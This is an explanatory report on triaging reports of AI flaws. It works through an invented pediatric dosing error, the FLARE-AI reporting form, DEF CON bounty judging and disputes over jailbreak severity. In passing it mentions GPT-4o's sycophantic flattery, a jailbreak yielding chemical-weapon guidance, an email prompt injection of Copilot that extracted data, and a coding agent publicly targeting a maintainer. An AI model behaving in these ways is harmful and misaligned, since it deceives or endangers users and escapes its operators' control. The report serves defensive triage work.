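# Severity and Prevalence Triage for AI System Flaws

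## Flaw reports and the estimates that triage needs

A flaw report is a message to a company, or another body that handles such reports, saying that an AI system does something it should not. It may come from a security researcher, a customer or someone who came across the flaw by chance, and it may describe a chatbot that gives dangerous advice or an agent that leaks private files. Triage is the first sorting of these reports by urgency. The people who do it have to estimate how bad the harm could be, how often the failure will happen and whom it will affect before anyone has investigated.

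In an invented case, a parent asks an assistant how much of a fever medicine to give a child who weighs 33 pounds, about 15 kilograms. If the dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram, the right answer is 150 milligrams, but the assistant treats the 33 as kilograms and answers 330. This error always gives 2.2 times the correct dose, because a kilogram is about 2.2 pounds. Somebody sends the developer three transcripts of the error and nothing else.

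### Flaw, incident, hazard, vulnerability

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source system for reporting AI flaws, defines the four terms that people in this field most often confuse. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects of using the system. An incident is a real event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. A vulnerability has the same definition as a hazard, but it is the term security professionals use, usually with an attacker in mind, while safety engineers use "hazard". Flaw is the broadest of the four terms because it requires neither malice nor harm that has already happened.

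The dosing error is a flaw by any definition, because a rule against overdosing children exists even if no developer has written it down. It fits better as a hazard than as a vulnerability, because it can cause harm without an attack. It is also an incident if a parent typed the questions, because a real event has then breached a policy, even if the parent noticed the mistake and gave the right dose. If a tester typed them, there may have been no incident yet.

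The words "or implied" prevent a developer from resolving a flaw report by changing only the documentation. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) had defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design, which makes everything depend on what the developer wrote down. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of that definition at the DEF CON hacking conference, where 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. One participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it made up, although its documentation could be read as supporting that use. The panel amended the documentation to disclaim legal advice, but the model stayed the same. The drawback of including implied policies in the definition is that people will argue over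 what a policy implies.

### What triage settles and what it leaves

Software security teams have handled similar reports for decades, and AI developers have borrowed much of their routine. *CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, orders the phases as discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, and remediation. Triage happens during validation and prioritization. The triager checks whether the report is believable and new, decides who should work on it and how soon, and asks the reporter for any missing information. The triager can leave the flaw's cause, its exact rate, the full list of people it affects, and the choice of remedy to the investigation.

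Validating a report means reproducing the problem when that is easy, but the first person to read the report often lacks the time or equipment. CERT/CC advises that the triager can then weigh the reporter's reputation against the claim and its impact if true, or hold the report while asking for more information. Either way, the result is provisional. Rules for ranking flaws against each other come later and depend on the estimates.

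At DEF CON the panel had 200 reports to judge in two days. It ran quick checks first and fully reviewed only the reports that passed them. It returned most reports at the first stage because the flaw looked insignificant. McGregor and colleagues write that the most common problem was a report that demonstrated one instance of a known kind of failure when the panel wanted evidence of a systematic one. The panel would probably also have returned a report containing only three transcripts of a dosing error. Returning such reports was tolerable when the stakes were a bounty and a line in the documentation, but a team dealing with a possible overdose cannot reasonably wait for the reporter to gather statistical evidence.

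### The quantities and how they combine

Severity is how bad the harm is if the flaw takes effect. Here, it is the harm that 2.2 times the right dose does to a small child. The failure rate is the probability that the flaw appears in one relevant use, which here is a dosing question with a weight in pounds. The same flaw can therefore have a tiny rate per conversation and a large one per relevant question. Exposure is the number of relevant uses in a given period, across all products built on the model.

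Multiplying exposure by failure rate gives prevalence as a count, in this case wrong doses per month. Prevalence can also be a share of uses. Longpre and colleagues describe it as the extent to which an issue is widespread or frequent. An issue can be one without the other, as when a flaw spoils every answer in one little-used product or one answer in ten thousand across all products.

Recurrence means that a flaw occurs again after the first report, including after an attempted fix. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an example. In December 2024, the company's engineers found that its Claude models sometimes dropped the most likely next word when running on one type of chip, and they added a workaround. They removed it the following August because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which then began to degrade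 answers.

The expected harm in a period ties most of this together:

expected harm = exposure × failure rate × chance that a failure leads to harm × average size of that harm

or, in letters, H = N × f × c × s. Some invented numbers show how it runs. Say parents ask 20,000 relevant questions a month (N) and the assistant gets 5% of them wrong (f). That makes 1,000 wrong doses. Most parents check the box, or measure out something else, and one wrong dose in 250 makes a child ill (c). That is four children a month. If each is ill for three days on average (s), the expected harm is 12 days of illness a month.

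The averages in the formula must describe the same population: f is taken over all relevant uses, c over the failures, and s over the failures that do harm. If a team takes its failure rate from a tester's awkward prompts and its exposure from the logs of ordinary users, the result has no clear meaning. The failures need not be independent, because expected values add even when they are not.

Even a correct average can hide rare, severe harm. An average illness of three days could mean that every affected child is ill for exactly three days, or that 99 in 100 are ill for one day and the other is ill for 201. In the second case, the flaw gravely injures one child about every 25 months, but H is still 12. Death is even harder to account for, because equating it to a number of days is a moral choice rather than a measurement. A triage team therefore has to record the worst plausible harm separately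 from the product.

Averages over uses can also hide how failures vary across users, platforms and time. One of the three bugs in Anthropic's postmortem sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which made the answers worse. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Yet about 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted. People who send many requests are more likely to be affected at least once. At a steady rate of 1% with no clustering, someone who sends 36 requests has a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. The actual failures were clustered because a conversation that had reached a wrong server tended to stay there, so some users fared much worse than others. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed under 0.0004% on Google's.

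### Why an AI flaw is harder to size than a software bug

An engineer can usually reproduce a bug in ordinary software by running the reported input on the reported version, although some bugs are intermittent. With a language model, this method can fail in several ways.

To begin with, outputs vary. A model assigns each candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word) a score z, and the system then draws one at random. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual rule, in which the probability of candidate i is

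P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that the developer or the customer chooses. Suppose, to simplify, that the dosing answer turns on a single token, and that at T = 1 the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of converting the weight. The assistant then errs in one run out of 20, and a triager who tries the question once will most likely see a correct dose. Halve the temperature and the odds are squared, to 361 to 1. The same flaw in the same model now spoils about 55 of the 20,000 monthly questions instead of 1,000.

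Fixing the temperature does not remove all the variation. The scores fluctuate between identical requests because providers batch each request with other users' requests and send successive requests to different chips. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of whether models refuse harmful requests consistently, found that decisions flipped between runs at a rate of 19.4% at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature 0. A single trial put 7.6% of prompts in the wrong class.

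Developers have started to write reproducibility requirements into their rules. For reports that hostile text can hijack a user's AI agent, OpenAI (2026) asks that the behaviour be reproducible at least half the time. That threshold is a sensible filter for reliable attacks, but it would exclude a report of the dosing flaw, which occurs one time in 20 and causes 1,000 wrong doses a month.

AI systems cannot be divided clearly into those that have been exploited and those that have not, as databases can, because a model that makes a mistake may be performing as expected. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report of one missed email is nearly worthless, and even thousands of misses may change nothing, but a simple method for getting past the filter is worth knowing. They also recognize that a developer cannot accept some failures even once. McGregor and colleagues discuss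 two real cases in which lawyers filed court papers citing case law that a chatbot had invented, and ask whether these errors were within the known error rate or signs of a deeper problem. In the dosing case, all three errors were off by the same factor of 2.2. Random errors would vary, so this points to a common mechanism, though it is little evidence of how often that mechanism operates.

Hosted models also change without notice. A customer can usually keep an old copy of a program, but a provider can replace a hosted model overnight, and once it repairs a fault, nobody outside can reproduce it. Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly one-token requests to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) from 10 providers for more than four months, and looked for shifts in the returned probabilities. They found nine likely changes on 14 endpoints from the provider Fireworks (2.2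 per endpoint per year) and eleven on 71 endpoints from Chutes (0.8 per endpoint per year). At those rates, if a week passes between a report and a rerun, the chance of a silent change in that week is between 1.5% and about 4%. So when a report about a bare endpoint does not reproduce, a silent change is a poor first guess.

Finished products can change faster. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a run of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes made within six weeks: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be brief. Each change affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. The company's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Customers who used the models directly through the API were not affected.

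That case also shows why "the model" is often the wrong unit. People use Claude in several versions and modes, through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products, and a flaw may be in any of these layers. At DEF CON the organisers had connected OLMo to its safety filter in a more permissive way than the panel expected, which made the combined system easier to trick. A flaw may also extend well beyond one developer, because attacks that work on one system often work on others. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, think a report should often go to a dozen or more organisations.

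### What the dosing team does not know

From three transcripts the developer's team can tell that the error is possible, that it has happened at least three times and that it multiplies the dose by 2.2. The numbers in the worked example above are not available to them. Their open questions include these:

- Did the reporter try three times or three thousand? Without the number of attempts, three failures give no rate.
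- Which model, version and product produced the answers, at what settings and on what date? Has anything changed since?
- What sets the error off? It might need a particular phrasing, such as "33 lb" without a full stop, or a particular medicine.
- How many people ask for a child's dose with a weight in pounds, and through which products?
- Did parents write the questions, and did any child receive the dose?
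- How many parents would follow the answer without checking it, and what would that amount of that medicine do, once or every few hours for two days?
- Does the team already have this flaw on file, perhaps with a fix under way that will or will not hold?
- Do other developers' assistants make the same mistake?

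## What an early report says and leaves out

The form a reporter fills in largely determines which of the dosing team's questions get an early answer. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found little agreement on what to ask. OpenAI's security form, run by the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, has 7 fields, while the form from MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, has 53. The other ten systems belong to Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Mozilla, the OECD, three public databases of AI failures, and OpenAI, which has a separate form for harmful content.

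A form with more fields does not always collect more information. Longpre and colleagues checked the forms against 29 kinds of detail, from the date of discovery to the access an attacker would need. OpenAI's 7-field form covers 11 of them, while its content form, with 12 to 15 fields, covers 8. The OECD's framework covers the most, at 21, but some governments use it internally, and the public cannot submit reports through it.

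The developers they consulted particularly stressed the lack of information identifying the system. Developers need the model, version, access route and location, since location affects which laws apply. Most forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. Without these details, reproducing a flaw can take many more runs. Suppose the dosing report names only the assistant, which comes in four versions and through three routes. If the error occurs in 5% of runs, the team needs 59 runs of each combination to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or 708 runs in all. If the reporter had also given the version and route, the team would have needed only 59.

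### Filling in the FLARE-AI form

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues showed prototypes of their form, FLARE-AI, to 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, and the others came from incident databases, security coordinators, bounty platforms, safety groups and policy bodies.

The finished form has eight steps, and it opens with three yes/no questions:

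- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If a reporter answers yes to the question about abuse material, the form ends the normal submission and directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The form sorts all other reports by the answers on harm and intent into four types: real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. A tester who had found the dosing error but knew of no child who had taken the dose would answer no to both questions and file a hazard report, and the form would then skip the questions about attackers.

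In the second step, reporters identify the affected system or answer "unknown", and can leave contact details. Later steps cover the kind of harm, the description, any policy the flaw may breach, the evidence and the reporter's plans for publication. Reporters choose the kind of harm before they write the description. In an early prototype, they chose it at the end, too late to guide what they wrote. In the last step, they download the report and pick who should receive it.

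Only six fields are required: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the classification, the description, the impact categories and the time. The longest path through the form has 30 fields. The optional fields include steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics, and a session identifier that lets a developer find the conversation in its logs. A reporter can submit a valid report without estimating severity or prevalence, or identifying the affected stakeholders.

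Even a full report may not help much with prevalence. The paper's appendix includes a sample report on an attack that recovered part of the internal weights of OpenAI models through the company's programming interface. It lists the severity as "high", the prevalence as "uncommon" and the affected stakeholders as "developers" and "organizations". It is hard to tell what "uncommon" refers to, because the one word has to cover both the failure rate and the exposure, and the attack may work nearly every time someone runs it while hardly anyone tries.

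The early prototype had a single severity rating. Academic researchers objected that sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users) or subtle misinformation can look minor for one person but be severe at scale. Longpre and colleagues therefore split the rating into harm to individuals and harm to society, although their sample still has a single value. The split is sensible, but a team should be careful about using the societal rating in the expected-harm formula. Anyone who rates the dosing flaw as severe for society has presumably already considered how many parents ask the question, so multiplying that rating by exposure would count those parents twice.

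The experts also found some of the stakeholder labels too vague. "Developers" could mean the people who build models or the people who build software on top of them, and it was unclear who belonged to "vulnerable populations". Reporters can now add a description in their own words. For the dosing flaw, a reporter could write "children whose parents give their weight in pounds".

It is still unclear whether any of this improves triage. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers use prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier, then fixed the places where people got stuck. They left to future work any comparison of FLARE-AI with existing forms on the number of reports, the efficiency of triage or the quality of coordination. They also did not test accuracy, which would require following reports until the real severity was known and comparing it with the triager's first estimate.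 The experts were mostly North American and European. When Zhu and colleagues released the tool as a demo in July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

### Burden, detail and publicity

Reporters wanted a short form, while recipients wanted a thorough one. Zhu and colleagues estimate that someone who wants to warn a dozen organisations could spend a day or more on forms. Many people will not do that, and a thin report is better than none because the recipient can at least ask a follow-up question. Following up requires contact details, which FLARE-AI makes optional so as not to deter anonymous reporters. As a result, recipients will not be able to follow up on some reports.

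FLARE-AI eases the conflict by hiding questions that do not apply. Designers could also choose the compulsory fields by who has the information. The dosing team can estimate from its logs how many people ask about children's medicines, which no reporter can do. Only the reporter knows how many attempts it took to get the three transcripts, and typing that number takes seconds. By this test, the number of attempts should be compulsory, at least for anyone who was testing on purpose, but FLARE-AI lists it under optional statistics. Some other fields require knowledge that reporters rarely have. For instance, the academics doubted that an outsider could tell whether training data or the developer's standing instructions had caused a flaw.

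Recipients also want to know whether a flaw is already public or soon will be. Companies and coordinators told Longpre and colleagues that this is critical for setting priorities, yet only the CERT/CC and Google forms collect it. Publication matters for an attack because anyone can then copy the method. Past use becomes a poor guide to future use, and the developer can no longer fix the flaw quietly. In the sample report, the reporter intends to publish within 30 days, which gives the recipient a deadline.

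A newspaper story about a hazard such as the dosing error would not help an attacker, and it would lead some parents to check the label. A "yes" in this field should therefore raise urgency much more for an attack than for a hazard.

### The DEF CON trial of statistical evidence

Generative Red Team 2, the 2024 DEF CON event at which a participant got OLMo to give made-up legal advice, was an early trial of requiring statistics in flaw reports. In an early version of *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell and Ghosh (2024) had already argued that problems in machine-learning models must meet thresholds of statistical validity. AI Village, which organised the event, reasoned that a vendor can dismiss any single bad output as a fluke because nobody expects a model to be right every time.

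Participants received a model card, a document describing what a model is for and how well it performs. Some of its claims were numerical, such as that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. To earn a bounty, a participant had to show that the card was wrong or incomplete. Staff of the Allen Institute and of UL Research Institutes, a safety-research organisation, played the vendor, and independent experts were available to settle disputes. McGregor and colleagues point out that because the platform logged every prompt and output, participants could not make misleading claims by selecting only the failures. The dosing team cannot rule out that kind of selection.

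The panel graded each report on significance, consistency with published tests, and evidence. AI Village's *Rubric* likens this grading to a crude version of CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities. The comparison is loose because "significance" meant whether the report showed a violation of the model card, and the rubric had no grade for the amount of harm. The event therefore tested how well people could prove that a model fails systematically, much more than whether they could agree on how bad the failure was.

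The panel changed the rules after half a day because, as AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains, a participant needs only about 100 guesses to find a failure in a system that behaves properly 99% of the time. The panel raised the main bounty tenfold, to $500, and added a $50 tier for a single prompt that produced a violation. It then rejudged the existing reports and paid more than 20 of the small bounties, mostly for jailbreaks, before closing that tier to jailbreaks. The number of attempts also matters for the dosing report, since three failures would be expected from 60 attempts at an error rate of 5% or from 3,000 attempts at 0.1%.

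Participants with a background in ordinary security found the new standard strange. Farley, in *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, recalls having to ask the panel what a model card was. The reviewers had asked which claim the report would disprove and how the card's failure rate compared with the observed one. Farley then ran 20 prompts 25 times each and submitted the results, and the panel requested more data. After further rounds, the panel accepted the report and changed the card. The revised card warned that altering prompts in a certain way could cut refusals of malicious requests from a nominal 90% to between 66% and 72%. This means failures could rise from 10% to roughly 30%, which is far more useful to know than that one prompt had worked.

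Farley is evidently the person McGregor and colleagues call "the security engineer", who was frustrated when the panel rejected single prompts and again when it stopped paying for single jailbreaks. The engineer received $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think the early $50 payments kept the engineer going, although the same payments also brought in large numbers of mass-produced jailbreaks. They recommend that vendors recognise single examples but limit how many they reward.

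The panel also once sent back the report on legal advice, which won the prize for the best single submission. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes submitting eight prompts that made OLMo give misinformation about the law with high probability. The panel wanted 20. Rerunning one prompt shows how often the model fails on that prompt, but it takes a variety of prompts to show whether the flaw affects a whole kind of use. For the dosing flaw, that would mean varying the medicine, weight and phrasing.

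More data did not settle every dispute, because whether an answer was harmful sometimes depended on what the user meant to do with it, and some content that is illegal or taboo in one country is acceptable in another. Spot checks showed that the arguments in several reports did not match the participants' own data. The tools also gave people no way to label outputs as safe or unsafe by hand. McGregor and colleagues consider manual labeling the most valuable feature a future event could add.

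The trial was small and labour-intensive. McGregor and colleagues put the payout at $7,400 from a pool of $10,000, while DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers’ Almanack* has $7,850 going to 48 people. On either figure, about nine in ten participants earned nothing. Judges read every report by hand and worked through the weekend, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024). The organisers later wrote in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* that vendors would have found the results hard to use at scale. They also wrote that they had wrongly assumed the tests behind the model card were accurate. That second problem is serious when a reporter has to show that a model does worse than its published failure rate, because an incorrect rate can make a good report look weak or a weak one look good.

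### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can also discount a correct warning because its statistics look good. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The fullest account is OpenAI's own *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

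The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who also blamed the system message, the standing instructions that launched with the update.

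Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company weighed the good results against a few people's unease and released the update.

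The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system message to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days meant a great deal of exposure.

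Writing on the day OpenAI published its account, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust the tests over the staff. That is fair, but the tests also had a more specific weakness. A test result counts against a warning only if the result would have been different if the warning were correct. The automated tests did not measure sycophancy, so their results would probably have looked good whether or not the warning was correct. The trial with users may have been worse than useless, because people often prefer a model that agrees with them, so their approval could have been a symptom of the flaw.

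A hypothetical example shows how much weight the staff's remarks might deserve. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers are three times as likely to say that something feels off when the fault is there. If they say so, the odds of a fault rise from 1:9 to 3:9, and the probability from 10% to 25%. Test results that are equally likely with or without the fault leave it at 25%. That seems ample reason to investigate for a few more days before releasing the update to hundreds of millions of people.

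The factor of three is the doubtful part, because OpenAI does not say how often its testers had complained about updates that turned out fine, and any earlier complaint seems prescient after a failure. If testers complain about every release, the factor is close to one and the remark is weak evidence of a problem. A company could estimate the factor by recording such remarks at every launch and comparing them with how the release turned out a few months later.

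OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when user trials look good, and it said it was adding tests for sycophancy. The same caution applies to the dosing report. The team should check how many of the medical questions used to test the assistant gave a child's weight in pounds. If none did, even a very high score on those questions is no reason to give the report low priority.

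### Arguments over severity

Reporters and developers also disagree about how much a proven flaw matters. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that AI companies listen but "contest severity", set their own timetables for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers, so even established testers meet this response. The companies grade jailbreaks by rubrics that outsiders cannot see, and a finding that one company puts in its top category may hardly interest another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies have a motive to mark findings down because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing.

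Their worst example involves no grading. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of prohibited request, and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automatic reply.

These accounts come from people with a stake in the matter, and they are hard to check. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but participants sign confidentiality agreements and cannot publish their findings without consent, so outsiders cannot compare the grades with the findings. There is a good reason for this secrecy, since criminals could use a published jailbreak before the flaw is fixed, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that Anthropic's terms cover even flaws the company has already fixed.

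Developers have put less on record, and much of what they have said is about scope. Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it directs people to the feedback options inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, saying that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. According to HackingPassion, a personal blog, Microsoft closed four reports about its Copilot assistant after deciding that they did not qualify as security vulnerabilities. Such a decision determines which department should deal with a flaw, but not how harmful the flaw is.

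The DEF CON panel objected most often to the evidence. But the person who sent the report may read a refusal for lack of evidence as a judgment that the harm is trivial. The difference matters because more test runs would answer an objection about evidence, while an objection about harm calls for an expert's opinion. A developer could avoid some of these disputes by stating which objection it has.

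Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and ask developers to publish a rubric detailed enough for a specialist to apply, and ideally to let an independent expert hear appeals. Senior managers would have to sign off any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often that happened. Anthropic went part of the way when, after a dispute over its model Claude Fable 5, it opened a channel for reporting cyberattack jailbreaks that requires no confidentiality agreement. For the dosing flaw, the independent expert would be a paediatrician or a pharmacist, who should first be asked what 330 milligrams of that medicine does to a child who should have had 150.

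## Estimating the worst plausible harm

The effect of 330 milligrams on the child depends on who measures it out, how many times it is given, and whether anyone notices the mistake. A triager can describe this as a chain of six links: the output, the person or system that acts on it, the action, the harm, the chance of catching the mistake, and the chance of reversing the damage. The worst plausible harm is the most serious outcome for which the triager can name and defend every link.

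| Link | Dosing case | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The assistant answers 330 mg when the right dose is 150 mg | The three transcripts |
| Who acts on it | A parent with a feverish child | The wording of the questions, and who uses the product |
| Action | The parent gives 330 mg and later repeats it | The assistant's advice on repeat doses, and the medicine's label |
| Harm | Unknown until someone checks the medicine | A pharmacist or a poison centre |
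| Catching it | The table on the box, a second carer, the marks on the syringe | The packaging, or a trial with parents |
| Reversing it | Stopping the medicine, or treatment in time | A clinician |

The transcripts show only the model's output. The other links between that output and harm depend on facts about parents, packaging and medicine, which the team can gather without running the model again. The team can therefore estimate severity from a single report, long before it can estimate a failure rate.

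### Arguing for each link

The severity of a harm can depend more on how people act on an output than on the output. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. In one, a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues call the model's error ordinary and attribute the severity to the procedure around it, which didn't require anyone to confirm the alert before armed officers responded. If a guard had looked at the image first, the same error might have taken up only a minute of the guard's time.

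The harm also has to depend on the AI system's behaviour. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) counts something as AI harm only if it would not have happened without that behaviour. It excludes the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train in Delhi, because staff had failed to deploy the brakes after a maintenance check. It includes the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because the car's model struggled to recognise jaywalkers as pedestrians. For the dosing flaw, the test is what the parent would have done without the assistant. Most would have read the box, so the flaw makes a difference.

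A bigger error is not always more dangerous, because people are more likely to catch it. A tenfold error would make the dose 1,500 milligrams, which might take a large part of the bottle, so many parents would stop and check, but an answer of 330 milligrams looks like a normal dose.

A figure like the 1 in 250 in the expected-harm formula could come from multiplying the probabilities of the links. Suppose 20% of parents who get the wrong answer give that dose, 20% of those keep giving it for several days without anyone noticing, and 10% of their children fall ill. The product is 0.004, or 1 in 250. Each percentage must describe only the cases that got through the previous link. For instance, parents who didn't read the box before the first dose are probably less likely than average to read it before the fifth.

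### Plausible and imaginable harm

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), an OECD paper, defines an AI hazard as something that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. It attaches no probability to "plausibly", and people apply such words differently. Jiao and colleagues had two annotators mark incidents in which a worst case was plausible but the reports left it unclear whether harm had fully occurred. On a sample of 150 incidents, the annotators' agreement on this mark had a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each annotator had marked half the incidents, that score would mean they disagreed on about one in five.

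A triager can make the judgement less arbitrary by asking what makes each link between the flaw and the harm likely in this case. The evidence might be a log, a precedent, a known habit of users or the design of the product. If the only support for a link is that nobody can rule it out, the harm that depends on it is imaginable rather than plausible.

Someone on the dosing team might propose a case in which the child has an undiagnosed liver disease, a grandparent is also giving a cold remedy with the same ingredient, and the family cannot reach a hospital. Each of these happens, but if their chances are 1 in 100, 1 in 20 and 1 in 10, and they are independent, all three occur together for one child in 20,000. In the worked example, 40 children a month get the wrong dose for several days, so the team would expect this case about once in 42 years.

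But a company with a hundred times as many users would expect it every five months. Whether a harm is plausible or merely imaginable therefore varies with exposure, and a very large developer has to take seriously some chains of events that a small one can reasonably ignore.

### Three days of wrong doses

The assistant's answer comes to 22 milligrams per kilogram. Suppose the label allows a dose every six hours, and the parent asks once and keeps using the answer. The second wrong dose brings the total to 660 milligrams, already more than the 600 the child should get in a day. After four doses, the child has had 1,320 milligrams, or 88 per kilogram. After three days, the child has had twelve overdoses, totaling 3,960 milligrams instead of 1,800.

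Whether this injures the child depends on the medicine. The team should ask about several days of dosing as well as a single dose, because the body may not clear one dose before the next arrives. Suppose a pharmacist says that harm becomes a concern above 75 milligrams per kilogram a day. The child passes that level with the fourth dose in a day. If the level is 150, the child passes it only with the seventh dose, and the worst plausible harm is much milder. Both levels are invented to show the arithmetic and are not medical guidance. The team should mark this link as unconfirmed until a clinical source supplies the real level for the medicine in the transcripts.

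The same phone call can fill in the last two links. One is whether the early signs of an overdose resemble the illness that the parent is already treating. If they do, the parent may keep giving the medicine, or even give more. The other is how long after the first dose treatment still works. A parent who notices on the second day may be in time with one medicine and too late with another.

### Agents with tools and permissions

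An agent can carry out the action itself. Suppose the assistant also programs an automatic medicine dispenser for families who own one. If it enters the same wrong number, no parent has to decide to follow it, so the first of the three percentages above rises from 20% to nearly 100%. If the other two stay the same, the chance that a wrong answer makes a child ill rises from 1 in 250 to about 1 in 50.

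The severity estimate should account for the agent's permissions, because an agent that can only draft an email is much safer than one that can send it. For each tool, the triager needs to know what the agent can change, whose data or money it can reach, whether a person must approve the action, and whether anyone can undo it.

The permissions a triager has to consider depend on the flaw. If an agent makes a mistake in converting pounds, the worst plausible harm covers only the actions that use the wrong number. But an attacker who hijacks the agent can choose among everything it is allowed to do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites an exploit of Microsoft 365 Copilot in which testers put malicious instructions in an email that reached the agent's context and could then extract sensitive information without the user's knowledge. For a flaw like this, the triager should start from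 the most damaging permission and work back.

An approval step reduces severity only if the person can see the mistake. If the message reads only "Save this dosing schedule?", a parent has little to check. Showing "33 kg" next to the child's name would give many parents a chance to notice that the weight is wrong.

Agents can also repeat an error quickly. The number of wrong actions before discovery is roughly the rate of wrong actions multiplied by the time until someone notices. If an agent enters 40 wrong doses an hour into hospital charts and nobody notices for eight hours, staff have 320 entries to correct, and some patients may already have received a wrong dose.

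Stopping the agent may also be hard. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball et al., 2026) includes a case in which a coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its proposed change. No one had identified the agent's operator or underlying model, so the maintainer had no obvious person to ask to switch it off.

### The OECD, CSET and MIT scales

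Once the team has named the worst plausible harm, it needs a way to compare that harm with others. The best-known scales for AI incidents were built for definitions, research and statistics, and they only partly suit triage.

Perset and Aranda sort actual harm into incidents, serious incidents and disasters, and potential harm into hazards and serious hazards. An incident that causes a death is serious. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The dosing flaw would be a serious hazard if a child could plausibly die from it, even if no child has yet taken the wrong dose.

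Hoffmann and Frase's framework for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, such as injury or lost money, from intangible harm, such as psychological distress or a violation of rights. The framework had no severity levels in 2023, but it does record how close harm came to occurring.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate reported incidents on a five-level scale in each of 13 categories of harm. Ten come from CSET, and MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

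| | Perset and Aranda (OECD) | Hoffmann and Frase (CSET) | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Incident, serious incident, disaster; hazard, serious hazard | Harm event, near miss, issue; no severity levels | Negligible, minor, substantial, severe, catastrophic |
| Physical harm | Part of harm to health | Tangible; even scraped skin counts in CSET's own version | Own category |
| Financial harm | Part of harm to property | Tangible | Own category |
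| Psychological harm | Part of harm to health | Intangible; an optional category | Own category |
| Societal harm | Under infrastructure, rights or communities | Mostly intangible, such as harm to democratic norms | Several categories, but only for single incidents |

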